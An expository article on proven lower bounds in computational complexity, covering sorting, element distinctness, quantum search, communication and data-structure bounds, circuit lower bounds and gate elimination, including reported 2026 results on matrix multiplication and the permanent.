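# Proven lower bounds and the room left for faster algorithms

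## What upper and lower bounds are

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory and other resources a computer needs to solve a problem. An upper bound on running time is a time that some known algorithm never exceeds on inputs of a given size. A lower bound is a time that every possible algorithm, including those not yet discovered, must reach on some input of that size. When the two bounds match, meaning they agree up to a constant factor, the known algorithm is provably optimal to within that factor.

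Matching bounds are rare. For most important problems, nobody can prove that the known algorithms are close to the best possible, and for many, nobody can even rule out an algorithm that takes little more time than reading the input. In his Turing Award lecture, published in 1983, Stephen Cook said that no one knew a lower bound above linear time, on a general-purpose model of a computer, for any problem in NP, a class that includes many scheduling, routing and design problems. (He presumably meant naturally occurring problems, since theorists can construct artificial ones that provably take longer.) *Lower bounds and complete problems in nondeterministic linear time and sublinear space* quotes Cook's remark and says the situation was fundamentally the same two decades later. It also quotes the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, who wrote in 2000 that he and his colleagues expected satisfiability,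 or SAT (deciding whether a logical formula can be made true), to take exponential time but could not prove that it takes more than linear time.

The list of exceptions grew in November 2026, when OpenAI released a preprint claiming a lower bound for matrix multiplication with the same exponent, 9/4, as an algorithm it had published in October. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had never expected any lower bound of this kind to be much easier than the most famous open problem in the field. He also reported matching bounds, from the same evening, for the Fourier transform, a basic operation of signal processing. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, points out that the matrix result comes with only a partial machine-checked proof. Both results apply to restricted kinds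 of computation, so they don't resolve Cook's complaint about general-purpose computers.

### Measuring running time

A computational problem is a rule that assigns to each input a correct output, or a set of acceptable ones. For sorting, the input is a list and the output is the same list in order. The letter n stands for the input size, usually a count of bits or items, and the choice of what to count affects how running time is described. In factoring, n is the number of digits, so trying every possible divisor takes time exponential in n. For matrices, n is the side length, so each matrix has n² entries and a method that takes n² steps is linear in the size of the input.

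Inputs of the same size can differ a lot in difficulty, so theorists mostly quote the worst case T(n), the largest number of steps the algorithm takes on any input of size n. They then ignore whatever depends on the particular machine. The statement T(n) = O(f(n)), read "big O", means that there are constants c and n₀ such that T(n) ≤ c·f(n) for every n ≥ n₀. For example, an algorithm that takes 3n² + 50n + 200 steps runs in time O(n²), because 4n² is larger from n = 54 onwards. The statement T(n) = Ω(f(n)), read "big Omega", means that T(n) ≥ c·f(n) for some positive c and all large n. A small o, as in o(n), means anything that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows.

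Sorting shows what the notation captures. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and compares each with those already in place until it finds the right slot, which on a badly ordered list comes to something like n² steps. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the two sorted halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. A million items allow about 20 rounds of halving, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, and each round of merging handles every item once. That makes about 20 million steps, or n log n with the logarithm taken to base 2. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the two growth rates compare as follows:

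| Items | n² steps | Time | n log n steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.001 seconds | 10,000 | 0.00001 seconds |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 17 minutes | 20 million | 0.02 seconds |
| 1 billion | 10^18 | 32 years | 30 billion | 30 seconds |

For a thousand items, no user would notice the difference. For a million, the difference is a factor of 50,000, and a machine a thousand times as fast would still need a second for the n² method. Merge sort is also one of the rare algorithms with very little room for improvement. A counting argument proves that any sorting method based on comparisons needs at least 18.5 million comparisons on some list of a million items, and merge sort never uses more than 19 million.

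### Why lower bounds are harder to prove

An upper bound U(n) means that some algorithm finishes within U(n) steps on every input of size n. A lower bound L(n) means that every correct algorithm takes at least L(n) steps on some input of size n. Proving an upper bound requires presenting one algorithm and analysing it, which *O-notation in algorithm analysis* (2013) describes as often easy for a solvable problem. A lower bound proof must cover every program anyone could write, including programs that rely on mathematics nobody has discovered.

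The same asymmetry applies to judging whether an existing algorithm is the best possible. Finding a better one proves that it is not, but failing to find one, however long the search, does not prove that it is. *ETH-tight algorithms for finding surfaces in simplicial complexes of bounded treewidth* (2022) makes this point and adds the practical concern that researchers may spend years trying to improve an algorithm that nobody can improve.

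A record from route planning illustrates the difference between upper and lower bounds, although it concerns the length of a route rather than the running time of a program. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how researchers then worked to prove how short a tour could be. By June they had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, which left at most 69 units to save. The proven minimum reached the length of Helsgaun's tour only on 20 May 2004, after a computation equivalent to about 85 years on one processor. The tour had not changed in those fourteen months. This was easier than proving a lower bound for algorithms, because a fixed map has finitely many tours and a computer can, with clever methods, rule out every shorter one. There are infinitely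 many possible algorithms, so a computer cannot eliminate them in the same way.

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer could try all 2^n strings of that length (with symbols reduced to bits), but this is hopeless for n = 1,000. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) recounts that Gödel saw that the slowness of this method does not rule out a much faster one, and that it is far from obvious how to prove that none exists.

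### Models of computation

A lower bound applies to every possible algorithm within a particular model of computation, and it may not hold outside that model. The model specifies which steps an algorithm can take and how much time or other resource each step uses.

In the comparison model, an algorithm can get information about its data only by comparing two items to see which is larger. The lower bound of 18.5 million comparisons for sorting a million items applies only in this model. Radix sort avoids this bound because it never compares two items. Given a million 32-bit whole numbers, it puts them into 65,536 bins according to their last 16 bits, collects them in bin order, and repeats this with the first 16 bits. These two passes sort the numbers, and for numbers of fixed length the running time grows only linearly with how many there are.

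The word RAM (random-access machine), the model in which radix sort runs, is the closest of the models here to an ordinary computer. Its memory consists of words of w bits, with w at least log n so that one word can hold an address. Reading, writing, adding, comparing or shifting a word takes one step. Programmers who discuss running time without naming a model usually mean something like the word RAM.

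A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns n input bits into an output, and its size is the number of gates. Each input length has its own circuit. Circuits are attractive for proving lower bounds because they are fixed, finite objects with no loops or memory to track. Unrolling any program that runs for T steps gives circuits of size polynomial in T, so a proof that some problem needs circuits larger than every polynomial would also show that no polynomial-time program solves it.

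An arithmetic circuit (also called an algebraic circuit) works on whole numbers, fractions or elements of some other number system, with gates for addition, subtraction, multiplication and sometimes division. It has no access to the digits of a number. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, describes the new matrix result, a theorem that any such circuit for multiplying two n-by-n matrices contains at least n^2.25/2 multiplication or division gates. A Russian news report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), adds that the machine-checked part covers only circuits without division, and that no one had announced an independent review when the report appeared on 25 November. No one has proved the same bound for Boolean circuits. Gasarch thinks it probably holds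 for them too, but a method that works on the bits of the entries could still turn out to be faster.

A comparison Fortnow draws in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) shows how much weaker arithmetic circuits may be than Boolean ones. Deciding whether a Boolean circuit with just two layers of gates ever outputs "true" is among the hardest problems in NP. The algebraic counterpart is deciding whether an arithmetic circuit computes a nonzero polynomial. For circuits of moderate size and degree, a fast randomized test does this by plugging in random numbers and checking whether the result is zero.

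### P, NP and NP-completeness

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning at most a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Theorists treat polynomial time as the rough definition of "efficient". One reason is that switching from one standard machine model to another may turn n² into n³, but not into an exponential (quantum computers may be an exception). Another is that a polynomial-time program that calls a polynomial-time subroutine still runs in polynomial time.

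NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is the travelling salesman problem in the form "Is there a round trip through these cities of at most 1,000 kilometres?" A suitable route proves a "yes", and anyone can check it by adding up the distances. A "no" has no equally obvious proof. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial", and it includes every problem in P. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that every problem with easily checked answers also has an efficient method for finding them. Eurasia Review reported that the question was still open in early December 2026.

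A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it, where a reduction is a polynomial-time translation of inputs that preserves the answer. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Stephen Arthur Cook* credits Cook's 1971 paper with laying the foundations of this theory. SAT is NP-complete, and so is the travelling salesman problem in the form above. Because NP-complete problems all reduce to one another, a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all. A proof that one of them needs more than polynomial time would settle P versus NP, which is why no one has proved that any exponential-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem is optimal. Researchers instead prove conditional lower bounds, which hold only if some unproven hypothesis about hardness is true.

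### Three gaps

People who ask how much faster an algorithm could get may have any of three distances in mind.

One gap is between the best known algorithm and the best proven lower bound. Both are public, so anyone can look this gap up, and it is often very large. To compute the permanent of an n-by-n matrix, for example, you pick one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the picked entries, and add up the products over all possible ways of picking. The best known method takes about 2^n steps (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). In November 2026 Anthropic published a landmark proof that arithmetic circuits for the permanent need size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), which grows faster than any polynomial. If the constant hidden in the Ω were 1, which the theorem does not guarantee, the lower bound for n = 1,000 would be roughly three million gates for a matrix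 with a million entries. The best known method would take about 2^1,000 steps, a number with 302 digits.

Headroom is the gap between the best known algorithm and the fastest one possible. It can't exceed the gap between the best known algorithm and the proven lower bound, but it may be much smaller, or zero, and usually nobody knows its size. Matrix multiplication is a rare case where all these quantities can be compared. In September 2026 the best known exponent was 2.371177, from Google DeepMind, and the proven lower bound was 2. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, that left room for at most a 30-fold speed-up. OpenAI's October algorithm lowered the exponent to 2.25, which is a 3-fold speed-up at that size. If the November lower bound holds, that 3-fold speed-up was all the headroom for arithmetic circuits, and the rest of the apparent room existed only because the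 older lower bound was weak.

A problem need not have a fastest algorithm. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) gives the example of a sequence of algorithms with exponents 2.1, 2.01, 2.001 and so on, each better than the last. In that case, headroom means the distance to the limit that the exponents approach.

Theoretical and practical speed can also differ, because big-O notation hides constant factors and a worst case may almost never occur. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that quicksort is usually faster than merge sort, even though quicksort needs n² steps on unlucky inputs and merge sort never does. The same essay notes that engineers routinely solve large SAT problems, and that someone has found and proved the best tour for a travelling salesman instance of 85,900 cities, even though these problems are NP-complete. Aaronson's 2011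 essay compares an exponential algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps with a polynomial one that takes n^10,000 steps. At n = 1,000, the exponential algorithm finishes at once and the polynomial one never will. He adds that such cases are rare, and that polynomial time has matched practical efficiency often enough for theorists to be comfortable equating the two.

Better code and specialized hardware can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude without changing any bounds. For example, sorting algorithms in the comparison model can be improved by at most a constant factor, but programmers still make sorting faster.

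## Problems whose best algorithms are provably optimal

Sorting by comparisons is the textbook case of matching bounds. A list of n different items can be in any of n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders. Each order needs a different rearrangement, so a correct algorithm must reach a different end point for each.

You can draw any comparison sort as a binary tree, called a decision tree. The root is the first comparison, the two branches from each comparison lead to the algorithm's next step after a yes or a no, and each leaf is a finished ordering. If no path contains more than h comparisons, the tree has at most 2^h leaves, because each comparison at most doubles the number of outcomes. A correct algorithm needs at least one leaf for each of the n! possible orderings of n items, so 2^h ≥ n!, or h ≥ log₂(n!).

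The larger half of the factors in n! are each at least n/2, so n! is at least (n/2)^(n/2) and h is at least (n/2)·log₂(n/2). This grows like n log n, and a finer estimate gives n log₂ n − 1.44n. Three items have six possible orders, and two comparisons can distinguish only four of them, so sorting three items takes three comparisons. For a million items, the formula gives the earlier bound of 18.5 million comparisons, and merge sort's worst case is only 2.5% higher. The counting argument does not always give the exact minimum. For 12 items it gives 29 comparisons, but the true minimum is 30.

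Random choices don't help a sorting algorithm much, because the average number of comparisons over all n! orders of the input is also at least log₂(n!). Even a quantum computer needs on the order of n log n comparisons.

### Sorting without comparisons

The doubling argument does not apply to radix sort, because a step that puts a number into one of 65,536 bins has 65,536 possible outcomes instead of two. Many integer sorting methods work this way. *Parallel Integer Sort* (2024) describes them as treating each key as a number in some base and processing one digit per round.

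Nobody has proved that sorting whole numbers on a word RAM takes more than linear time. Radix sort takes linear time when words have about log n bits. According to *Beating Trivial Time for Tricky Triangle Tasks* (2026), a method by Belazzougui, Brodal and Nielsen takes linear time when words have at least about (log n)² log log n bits, and whether linear time is possible for word sizes in between is a longstanding open problem. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, those sizes run from about 20 bits to about 1,700.

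In 2026 an integer sorting algorithm also beat the comparison bound for data on disk. When data do not fit in memory, the slow step is moving blocks between disk and memory, so theorists count only those transfers. In 1988 Aggarwal and Vitter proved matching upper and lower bounds for comparison sorting in this setting. For N numbers, a memory that holds M of them and blocks of B numbers, the bound is proportional to (N/B)·[1 + log(N/M)/log(M/B)]. They proved that the same limit applies even if comparisons take no time, as long as blocks hold at least log N numbers and the algorithm moves each number as an indivisible object. They left open whether an algorithm could do better by working on the bits of the numbers.

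In 2019 Farhadi and three co-authors proved that external-memory integer sorting could not be made faster if the multiple-unicast conjecture was true. The conjecture held that, in networks with two-way links carrying independent messages, nodes gain nothing by combining messages instead of splitting and forwarding them. Two groups refuted it in 2026. Li, Li and Liu (2026), in *Undirected Multiple-Unicast Network Coding and Faster External-Memory Integer Sorting*, then built a counterexample that also yields a faster sorting algorithm. The algorithm combines several streams of data into coded streams, rearranges those, and decodes them at the end.

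When M = 2B and N = B², comparison sorting needs on the order of B log B transfers, while the new algorithm needs on the order of B(log B)^(1−ε), with ε = 0.000015. For blocks of a million numbers, this saves about one transfer in 22,000, ignoring constant factors, which could easily outweigh the saving. Li and colleagues report a machine-checked proof of this version. They also describe a version, adapted from OpenAI's work on integer multiplication, that allows any ε below 1/2. At the same block size, it would cut transfers by a factor of up to about 4.5, again ignoring constants.

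### Element distinctness

The element distinctness problem is to decide whether any number occurs twice in a list of n numbers. Sorting the list and checking neighbours takes on the order of n log n steps, and no algorithm in the algebraic decision tree model can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Algorithms in this model can do more than compare numbers. At each step they can evaluate a polynomial of bounded degree in the input numbers, such as x₁x₂ − x₃, and branch on whether the result is positive, negative or zero.

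The proof treats a list of n real numbers as a point in n-dimensional space. The lists without repeats form n! separate regions, one for each order, because two numbers can't swap places continuously without becoming equal. If every test is linear, the lists that reach a given leaf form a convex set, so a "no repeats" leaf covers lists from only one region and the tree needs at least n! such leaves. With polynomials of higher degree, one leaf can cover several regions. A theorem from algebraic geometry limits the number of regions per leaf to c^(n+h) for a tree of depth h, where c depends only on the degree, so h must still grow at least in proportion to n log n.

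The same bound applies to other problems. For example, an algorithm that finds the two closest of n points also detects repeats, since the smallest distance is zero exactly when two points coincide.

A hash table avoids the bound by using each number to compute a memory address. Equal numbers get the same address, so the algorithm only has to compare numbers that share one, and the expected time is linear. *The Presort Hierarchy for Geometric Problems* (2026) notes more generally that a machine can use whole numbers in its input as addresses, and that lower bounds for real-valued algebraic decision trees then no longer apply.

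### Quantum search

Suppose one of N boxes contains a prize and the only way to find it is to query boxes. An ordinary computer may need to query almost all of them. Grover's quantum algorithm needs only about √N queries, and *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) proved that no quantum algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

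A quantum computer can query all the boxes at once, but only by spreading its state across them. The part of the state assigned to each box has an amplitude, and the squares of the amplitudes add up to 1. With N boxes and no clue where the prize is, a typical amplitude is 1/√N. The proof compares two runs of the same algorithm, one with the prize in a particular box and one with no prize. Each query can push the two states apart by only about 2/√N, and the steps between queries don't change the distance, so after k queries the states are at most about 2k/√N apart. Distinguishing them reliably requires a distance that doesn't shrink as N grows, so k must be at least proportional to √N. *Lecture Notes on Quantum Algorithms for Scientific Computation* (2022) gives a proof with the same structure, using a "fake algorithm" that receives no information about the marked item.

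For small k, a quantum computer that makes k queries to N boxes has about a 4k²/N chance of success, compared with k/N for an ordinary computer. With a trillion boxes and 1,000 queries, the chance is about four in a million instead of one in a billion.

This limit applies only to black-box search. Bennett and colleagues stress that it does not rule out a fast quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems. A SAT solver, for instance, can read the clauses of a formula instead of only testing whether assignments satisfy it.

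### Communication and streaming

Communication complexity measures how many bits two people must exchange to solve a problem, ignoring their own computation. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a string of n bits and want to know whether the strings are equal. If they may not use randomness or make mistakes, they must exchange at least n bits. With fewer bits, there are fewer than 2^n possible conversations, so there must be two different strings x and y for which the conversation is the same when both people hold x as when both hold y. If Alice holds x and Bob holds y, they also have that conversation and wrongly conclude that their strings are equal. If they may use randomness and accept a small chance of error, they can compare short random fingerprints of the strings, which takes only on the order of log n bits.

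A related argument limits the memory of streaming algorithms, which read their data once and in order. Suppose such an algorithm counts exactly how many different items have appeared from a catalogue of n items. Alice feeds it any selection of items and gives Bob the contents of its memory. For each item in the catalogue, Bob starts from a fresh copy of that memory, feeds in the item and checks whether the count rises, so he can work out exactly which items Alice chose. Since she had 2^n possible selections, the memory must contain at least n bits, or 125 megabytes for a catalogue of a billion items. A randomized algorithm that tolerates an error of a few per cent needs only a few kilobytes.

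### Data structures

A data structure stores information so that a program can answer many small requests about it quickly. The cell-probe model counts only the memory words that the program reads or writes for each request. Lower bounds in this model therefore also hold on a word RAM, which allows hashing and bit tricks. For a problem with one input and one answer, though, the model can't give more than a linear lower bound, because an algorithm could read the whole input and then compute the answer in steps that the model doesn't count.

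Predecessor search is the problem of storing n whole numbers so that, given any x, a program can quickly find the largest one no greater than x. Internet routers solve an equivalent problem when they forward packets. Binary search takes about log n comparisons, or 20 for a million numbers. In 1975, van Emde Boas published a structure that instead splits the bits of x into two halves. Finding which half to search next takes a constant number of steps, so a 64-bit number takes six rounds of halving. For numbers of ℓ bits, the search time is proportional to log ℓ.

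Researchers often conjectured that the O(log ℓ) time for predecessor search among n keys of ℓ bits each could be improved. In *Time-Space Trade-Offs for Predecessor Search*, Pătrașcu and Thorup (2006) proved that it cannot be for deterministic searches in an important case. When ℓ is a fixed multiple, greater than 1, of log n, and memory is at most n times a power of log n words, every such search needs on the order of log ℓ probes. With more memory, such as n^1.1 words, constant time is possible.

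Earlier proofs modeled a search as an exchange of messages between two parties, Alice and Bob. Alice holds x and sends the address of a word, and Bob holds the memory and replies with the word's contents. This method cannot distinguish n words of memory from n² words, because an address in the larger memory is only twice as long. Pătrașcu and Thorup developed a new technique based on the fact that a table's reply depends only on the current address, whereas Bob's can also depend on earlier messages.

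Union-find is the problem of keeping track of groups as they merge. A program must handle requests to merge the groups containing two given items and requests to find which group an item is in. The standard solution stores each group as a tree of pointers, attaches the smaller tree to the root of the larger one when groups merge, and after each lookup redirects every pointer along the path straight to the root. A sequence of m requests on n items then takes time proportional to m·α(m,n), where α, the inverse Ackermann function, grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any input that could occur. Fredman and Saks proved in 1989 that this is optimal in the cell-probe model, up to a constant factor. If the possible merges are known in advance, a program can run in linear time.

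### An optimal algorithm with an unknown running time

The same function α appears in the minimum spanning tree problem. The task is to link n points by choosing from m possible connections, each with a weight, so that the total weight is as small as possible. Chazelle's *A minimum spanning tree algorithm with inverse-ackermann type complexity* (2000) gives a deterministic algorithm that takes time proportional to m·α(m,n) and uses the weights only by comparing them.

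Two years later Pettie and Ramachandran published an algorithm that is provably optimal, although nobody knows how fast it is. Let T*(m,n) be the smallest number of comparisons with which any decision tree can solve every problem with m connections and n points. Their algorithm runs in time proportional to T*(m,n), whatever that number turns out to be. It works roughly as follows:

1. Split the network into pieces of at most about log log log n points, setting aside a limited number of connections that would interfere. For a billion points, a piece has about three.
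2. For every possible network of that size, search through all decision trees to find one that uses the fewest comparisons. The pieces are so small that this takes less than linear time.
3. Solve each piece with its optimal decision tree.
4. Shrink each piece to a single point. The remaining network has so few points for its number of connections that an older algorithm solves it in linear time.
5. Discard the connections that these steps have ruled out, shrink the network further, and repeat on what is left, which is smaller by a constant factor.

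Every step except the third takes linear time. The third step uses the fewest comparisons possible for each piece, and the pieces together can't require more than T*(m,n) comparisons, because the whole network could consist of just those pieces. The algorithm is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

T* has only been proved to lie between about m and about m·α(m,n). *Find a deterministic linear-time comparison-based MST algorithm* lists the question as open as of 10 August 2026. It also notes that linear time is possible on average with a randomized algorithm, and for integer edge weights on a word RAM. The gap matters little in practice because α is so small.

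### Problems that provably take exponential time

The bounds above are modest, and most hold only in restricted models. We can prove much larger bounds for general-purpose computers, but for less ordinary problems. The proofs use the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

In one task, the input is the text of a program P, n characters long. The correct answer is "no" if P, run on its own text, stops within n³ steps and outputs "yes". Otherwise, the correct answer is "yes". Simulating n³ steps of P takes fewer than n⁴ steps when n is large, so a program can solve this task in time n⁴.

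Suppose some program Q solves the task in at most c·n² steps. We can add meaningless comments to Q's text until its length n is larger than c, which makes c·n² less than n³. When Q runs on its own text, it stops within n³ steps, so the correct answer is the opposite of Q's output. Q is therefore wrong on that input, and no program solves the task in time proportional to n². This is called a diagonal argument because, in a table of programs against inputs, it reverses the entries on the diagonal, where each program runs on itself. The same argument with larger time limits shows that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time algorithm.

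Reductions extend this result from an artificial task to more natural ones. In 1981 Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that every problem solvable in exponential time reduces to generalised chess, the problem of deciding whether White can force a win from a given position on an n-by-n board, with as many pieces as needed and no rule that ends long games in a draw. They designed positions in which the play reproduces a computation step by step. Generalised chess therefore takes at least 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c above 0. Listing every position and working backwards from the won ones solves it in exponential time, so the upper and lower bounds are both exponential, though they do not match to within a constant factor.

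Presburger arithmetic is harder still. It consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition, "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is", but no multiplication of variables. For example, "for every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1" means that every number is even or odd. Presburger showed in 1929 that a mechanical procedure can decide whether any such statement is true. In 1974 Fischer and Rabin proved that every such procedure takes at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, again for some constant c above 0. Their proof uses short statements that express multiplication for enormous numbers, which is enough to encode very long computations. The running time of the known general methods has one more level of exponent than this lower bound.

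These proofs don't extend to scheduling, routing or SAT. Presburger statements and positions on large chessboards can encode any computation of exponential length, but nobody knows how to encode such computations in a problem whose solutions are quick to check. P lies inside NP, which lies inside the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The hierarchy theorem shows that P differs from the exponential-time class, so NP must differ from at least one of them, but nobody has proved which.

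The theorem also gives no bound for any fixed size. Ordinary chess has 64 squares, so a finite, though enormous, table could hold the answer for every position. Restricting the statements can make the problem easier too. Deciding whether some numbers satisfy a Presburger formula is only NP-complete if the formula doesn't use "for every" or "there is", and software-checking tools routinely solve large cases.

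### The bounds and their models

| Problem | Model | Bound, up to constant factors | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Comparisons | n log n comparisons | Reading the digits of the items |
| Sorting on disk | Comparisons, block transfers | (N/B)·[1 + log(N/M)/log(M/B)] transfers | Combining bits of different numbers |
| Element distinctness | Algebraic decision trees | n log n tests | Hashing |
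| Unstructured search | Quantum queries to a black box | √N queries | Structure that the algorithm can use |
| Equality of two strings | Deterministic communication | n bits | Randomness with a small chance of error |
| Exact count of different items | One-pass streaming | n bits of memory | Randomness and an approximate answer |
| Predecessor search | Cell probes, near-linear memory, ℓ a fixed multiple of log n | log ℓ probes | More memory |
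| Union-find | Cell probes | α(m,n) per request on average | Knowing the possible merges in advance |
| Minimum spanning tree | Deterministic comparisons of costs | T*(m,n), between m and m·α(m,n) | If T* is more than linear: random choices or whole-number costs |
| Generalised chess | General-purpose computers | At least 2^(n^c) steps | A fixed board size |
| Presburger arithmetic | General-purpose computers | At least 2^(2^(cn)) steps | A fixed statement length |

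## Why so few superlinear lower bounds have been proven

Almost every function is hard to compute. Claude Shannon showed this in 1949 by comparing the number of functions with the number of small circuits. For example, 20 input bits have 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations, and a function with one output bit can give either answer on each, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. In a circuit with s gates, each gate performs one of 16 operations on two signals, chosen from at most 20 + s, so there are at most (16(20 + s)²)^s circuits. For s = 30,000, that is less than 2^1,012,500. Therefore, fewer than one function in 2^36,000 has a circuit of 30,000 gates or fewer.

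A more careful count shows that almost every function of n input bits needs about 2^n/n gates. No function needs far more, because a circuit can compute any function by checking its input against a list of the inputs with answer "true", which takes on the order of n·2^n gates. The same counting argument works for other kinds of gates, and *Nearly optimal quantum circuits for Boolean oracles* (2026) applies it to quantum circuits.

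Shannon's argument does not identify a single hard function. You could define one as "the first function in alphabetical order that needs more than 30,000 gates", but computing it would mean searching through an absurd number of circuits. Theorists therefore look for an explicit function, which usually means one in NP. Their record for explicit functions, when gates can perform any operation on two bits, has crept up as follows (leaving out lower-order terms):

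| Year | Authors | Gates needed for n input bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Kloss and Malyshev | 2n |
| 1977 | Stockmeyer; Paul | 2.5n |
| 1984 | Blum | 3n |
| 2015 | Find and three co-authors | 3.01n |
| 2021 | Li and Yang | 3.1n |
| 2026 | Mishra and Santhanam (preprint) | 4n |

*3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions* (Li and Yang, 2021) is the source for the history up to 2021, and its bound held the record until this year. In October 2026, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (Li and Zhong, 2026) credited the preprint by Mishra and Santhanam with a lower bound of 3.5n. A month later, *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) cited the same preprint for 4n. For 1,000 input bits, 4n is 4,000 gates, while a random function needs about 2^990.

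Theorists chose most of the functions in the table to suit the proofs. The bound is weaker for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which every clause has three literals. Yianni and Allahyar prove that a circuit deciding 3-SAT needs about 17n/7 gates, or 2.43n, for formulas that take n bits to write in a particular format. The elementary bound for that format was n − 1. They checked their proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof.

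### Gate elimination

Most of these records were proven by gate elimination. You set one input bit to 0 or 1, remove the gates that this makes unnecessary, and repeat. If each step removes at least three gates, and the function still isn't constant after almost all of the n input bits are set, the circuit must have had at least about 3n gates.

Parity, the function that tells whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, is a good small example. Suppose a circuit computes the parity of four bits with AND and OR gates, and NOT gates cost nothing. *On Tightening The Bounds of Multiplexer* (2025) outlines the argument, which Schnorr published in 1974:

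1. Find a gate h that reads two input bits, x and y. One value of x fixes the output of h whatever y is, and one value of y does the same whatever x is. (If h is an AND gate, both values are 0.)
2. The bit x must also feed another gate, g. Otherwise, setting y to the value that fixes h would cut x off from the output, but parity depends on x whatever the other bits are.
3. Set x to the value that fixes h. Now h is constant and g has a constant input, so both can go. Since the circuit's output still varies, h can't be the output gate. It must feed some gate, which can also go. (If it feeds only g, then g is constant too, and a gate that g feeds can go instead.)
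4. What remains computes the parity of three bits, or its opposite. Repeat with another bit.

Three rounds leave a function of one bit and remove at least nine gates. Nine gates are also enough, because (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) computes the parity of two bits with three gates, and three such blocks give the parity of four bits. In general, the parity of n bits requires exactly 3(n − 1) gates.

If the circuit can also use XOR gates, which compute the parity of two bits, then n − 1 gates are enough to compute the parity of n bits. Fixing one input of an XOR gate never makes the gate constant, so fixing a bit may remove only one gate. In 2011 Demenkov and Kulikov instead set a bit equal to the parity of several others, which can make an XOR gate constant. They applied this to affine dispersers, functions that stay non-constant under many such substitutions, and removed three gates with each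 substitution.

One arrangement of gates then prevented further progress. Find and colleagues called its central gate "troubled" and counted troubled gates in their measure of a circuit's size, so that removing one also counted as progress. In their analysis, removing a gate could create up to four new troubled gates. Li and Yang showed through a long case analysis that removing a gate almost always creates at most one, which raised the bound from 3.01n to 3.1n.

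Gate elimination uses only a few gates around each bit it sets, so it removes a bounded number of gates for each of the n bits and gives a linear bound. Golovnev, Hirsch, Knop and Kulikov proved that the method can't give a lower bound above c·n gates, for some constant c that depends on how many substitutions the proof makes at each step. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) cites a limit of 5n for one formal version of the method, and says that nobody has found an explicit function in NP that needs even 10n gates.

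### Stronger bounds for weaker circuits

Theorists can prove much larger bounds for restricted circuits, such as monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates. In the 1980s Razborov, followed by Alon and Boppana, proved that monotone circuits need exponential size to detect a large clique, a group of points in a network that are all connected to one another. Clique detection is NP-complete, so for a while this looked like a way to settle P versus NP. But in 1988 Éva Tardos found a function that needs exponentially many gates without NOT and only polynomially many with it.

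Constant-depth circuits have a fixed number of layers, though each AND or OR gate can have any number of inputs. Håstad proved in the 1980s that a circuit with d layers needs 2^(Ω(n^(1/(d−1)))) gates to compute the parity of n bits. The proof fixes most of the input bits at random. This makes many gates constant and simplifies the others enough to merge two layers, but the function left to compute is still parity on the remaining bits. Repeating this eventually leaves a circuit too simple to compute parity.

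Håstad's bound is optimal for parity, and nobody had a better one for any explicit function until OpenAI published an improvement for three layers in 2026. Chukhin soon extended the improvement to any fixed number of layers, and Li and Zhong raised the bound again. For three layers and 10,000 input bits, ignoring constants, Håstad's bound is 2^100 gates and Li and Zhong's is about 2^365. Leslie Valiant showed in 1977 that a large enough bound for three layers would give the first superlinear bound for ordinary circuits of logarithmic depth, but for 10,000 input bits the exponent would have to exceed roughly 2,700.

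In a formula, the output of each gate feeds only one other gate, so the formula must recompute any intermediate result that it uses twice. Formulas made of AND, OR and NOT gates need about n² gates for parity, and about n³ for a function that Andreev designed for proving such bounds. *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) proves a bound for a more natural problem, which is to decide whether, among n vectors of d bits, two have no 1 in the same position. Formulas for this problem need on the order of n²d gates if d is somewhat larger than log n, and the obvious formula is about that size. This doesn't prove that computer programs need quadratic time, because they can store and reuse results.

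### SAT with very little memory

SAT has a proven superlinear lower bound on general-purpose machines, but only on those with very little memory. Ryan Williams proved in 2007 that no deterministic program can solve SAT in time n^1.801 with memory that grows more slowly than every fixed power of n. That is too little memory to store a value for each variable, and practical SAT solvers use far more.

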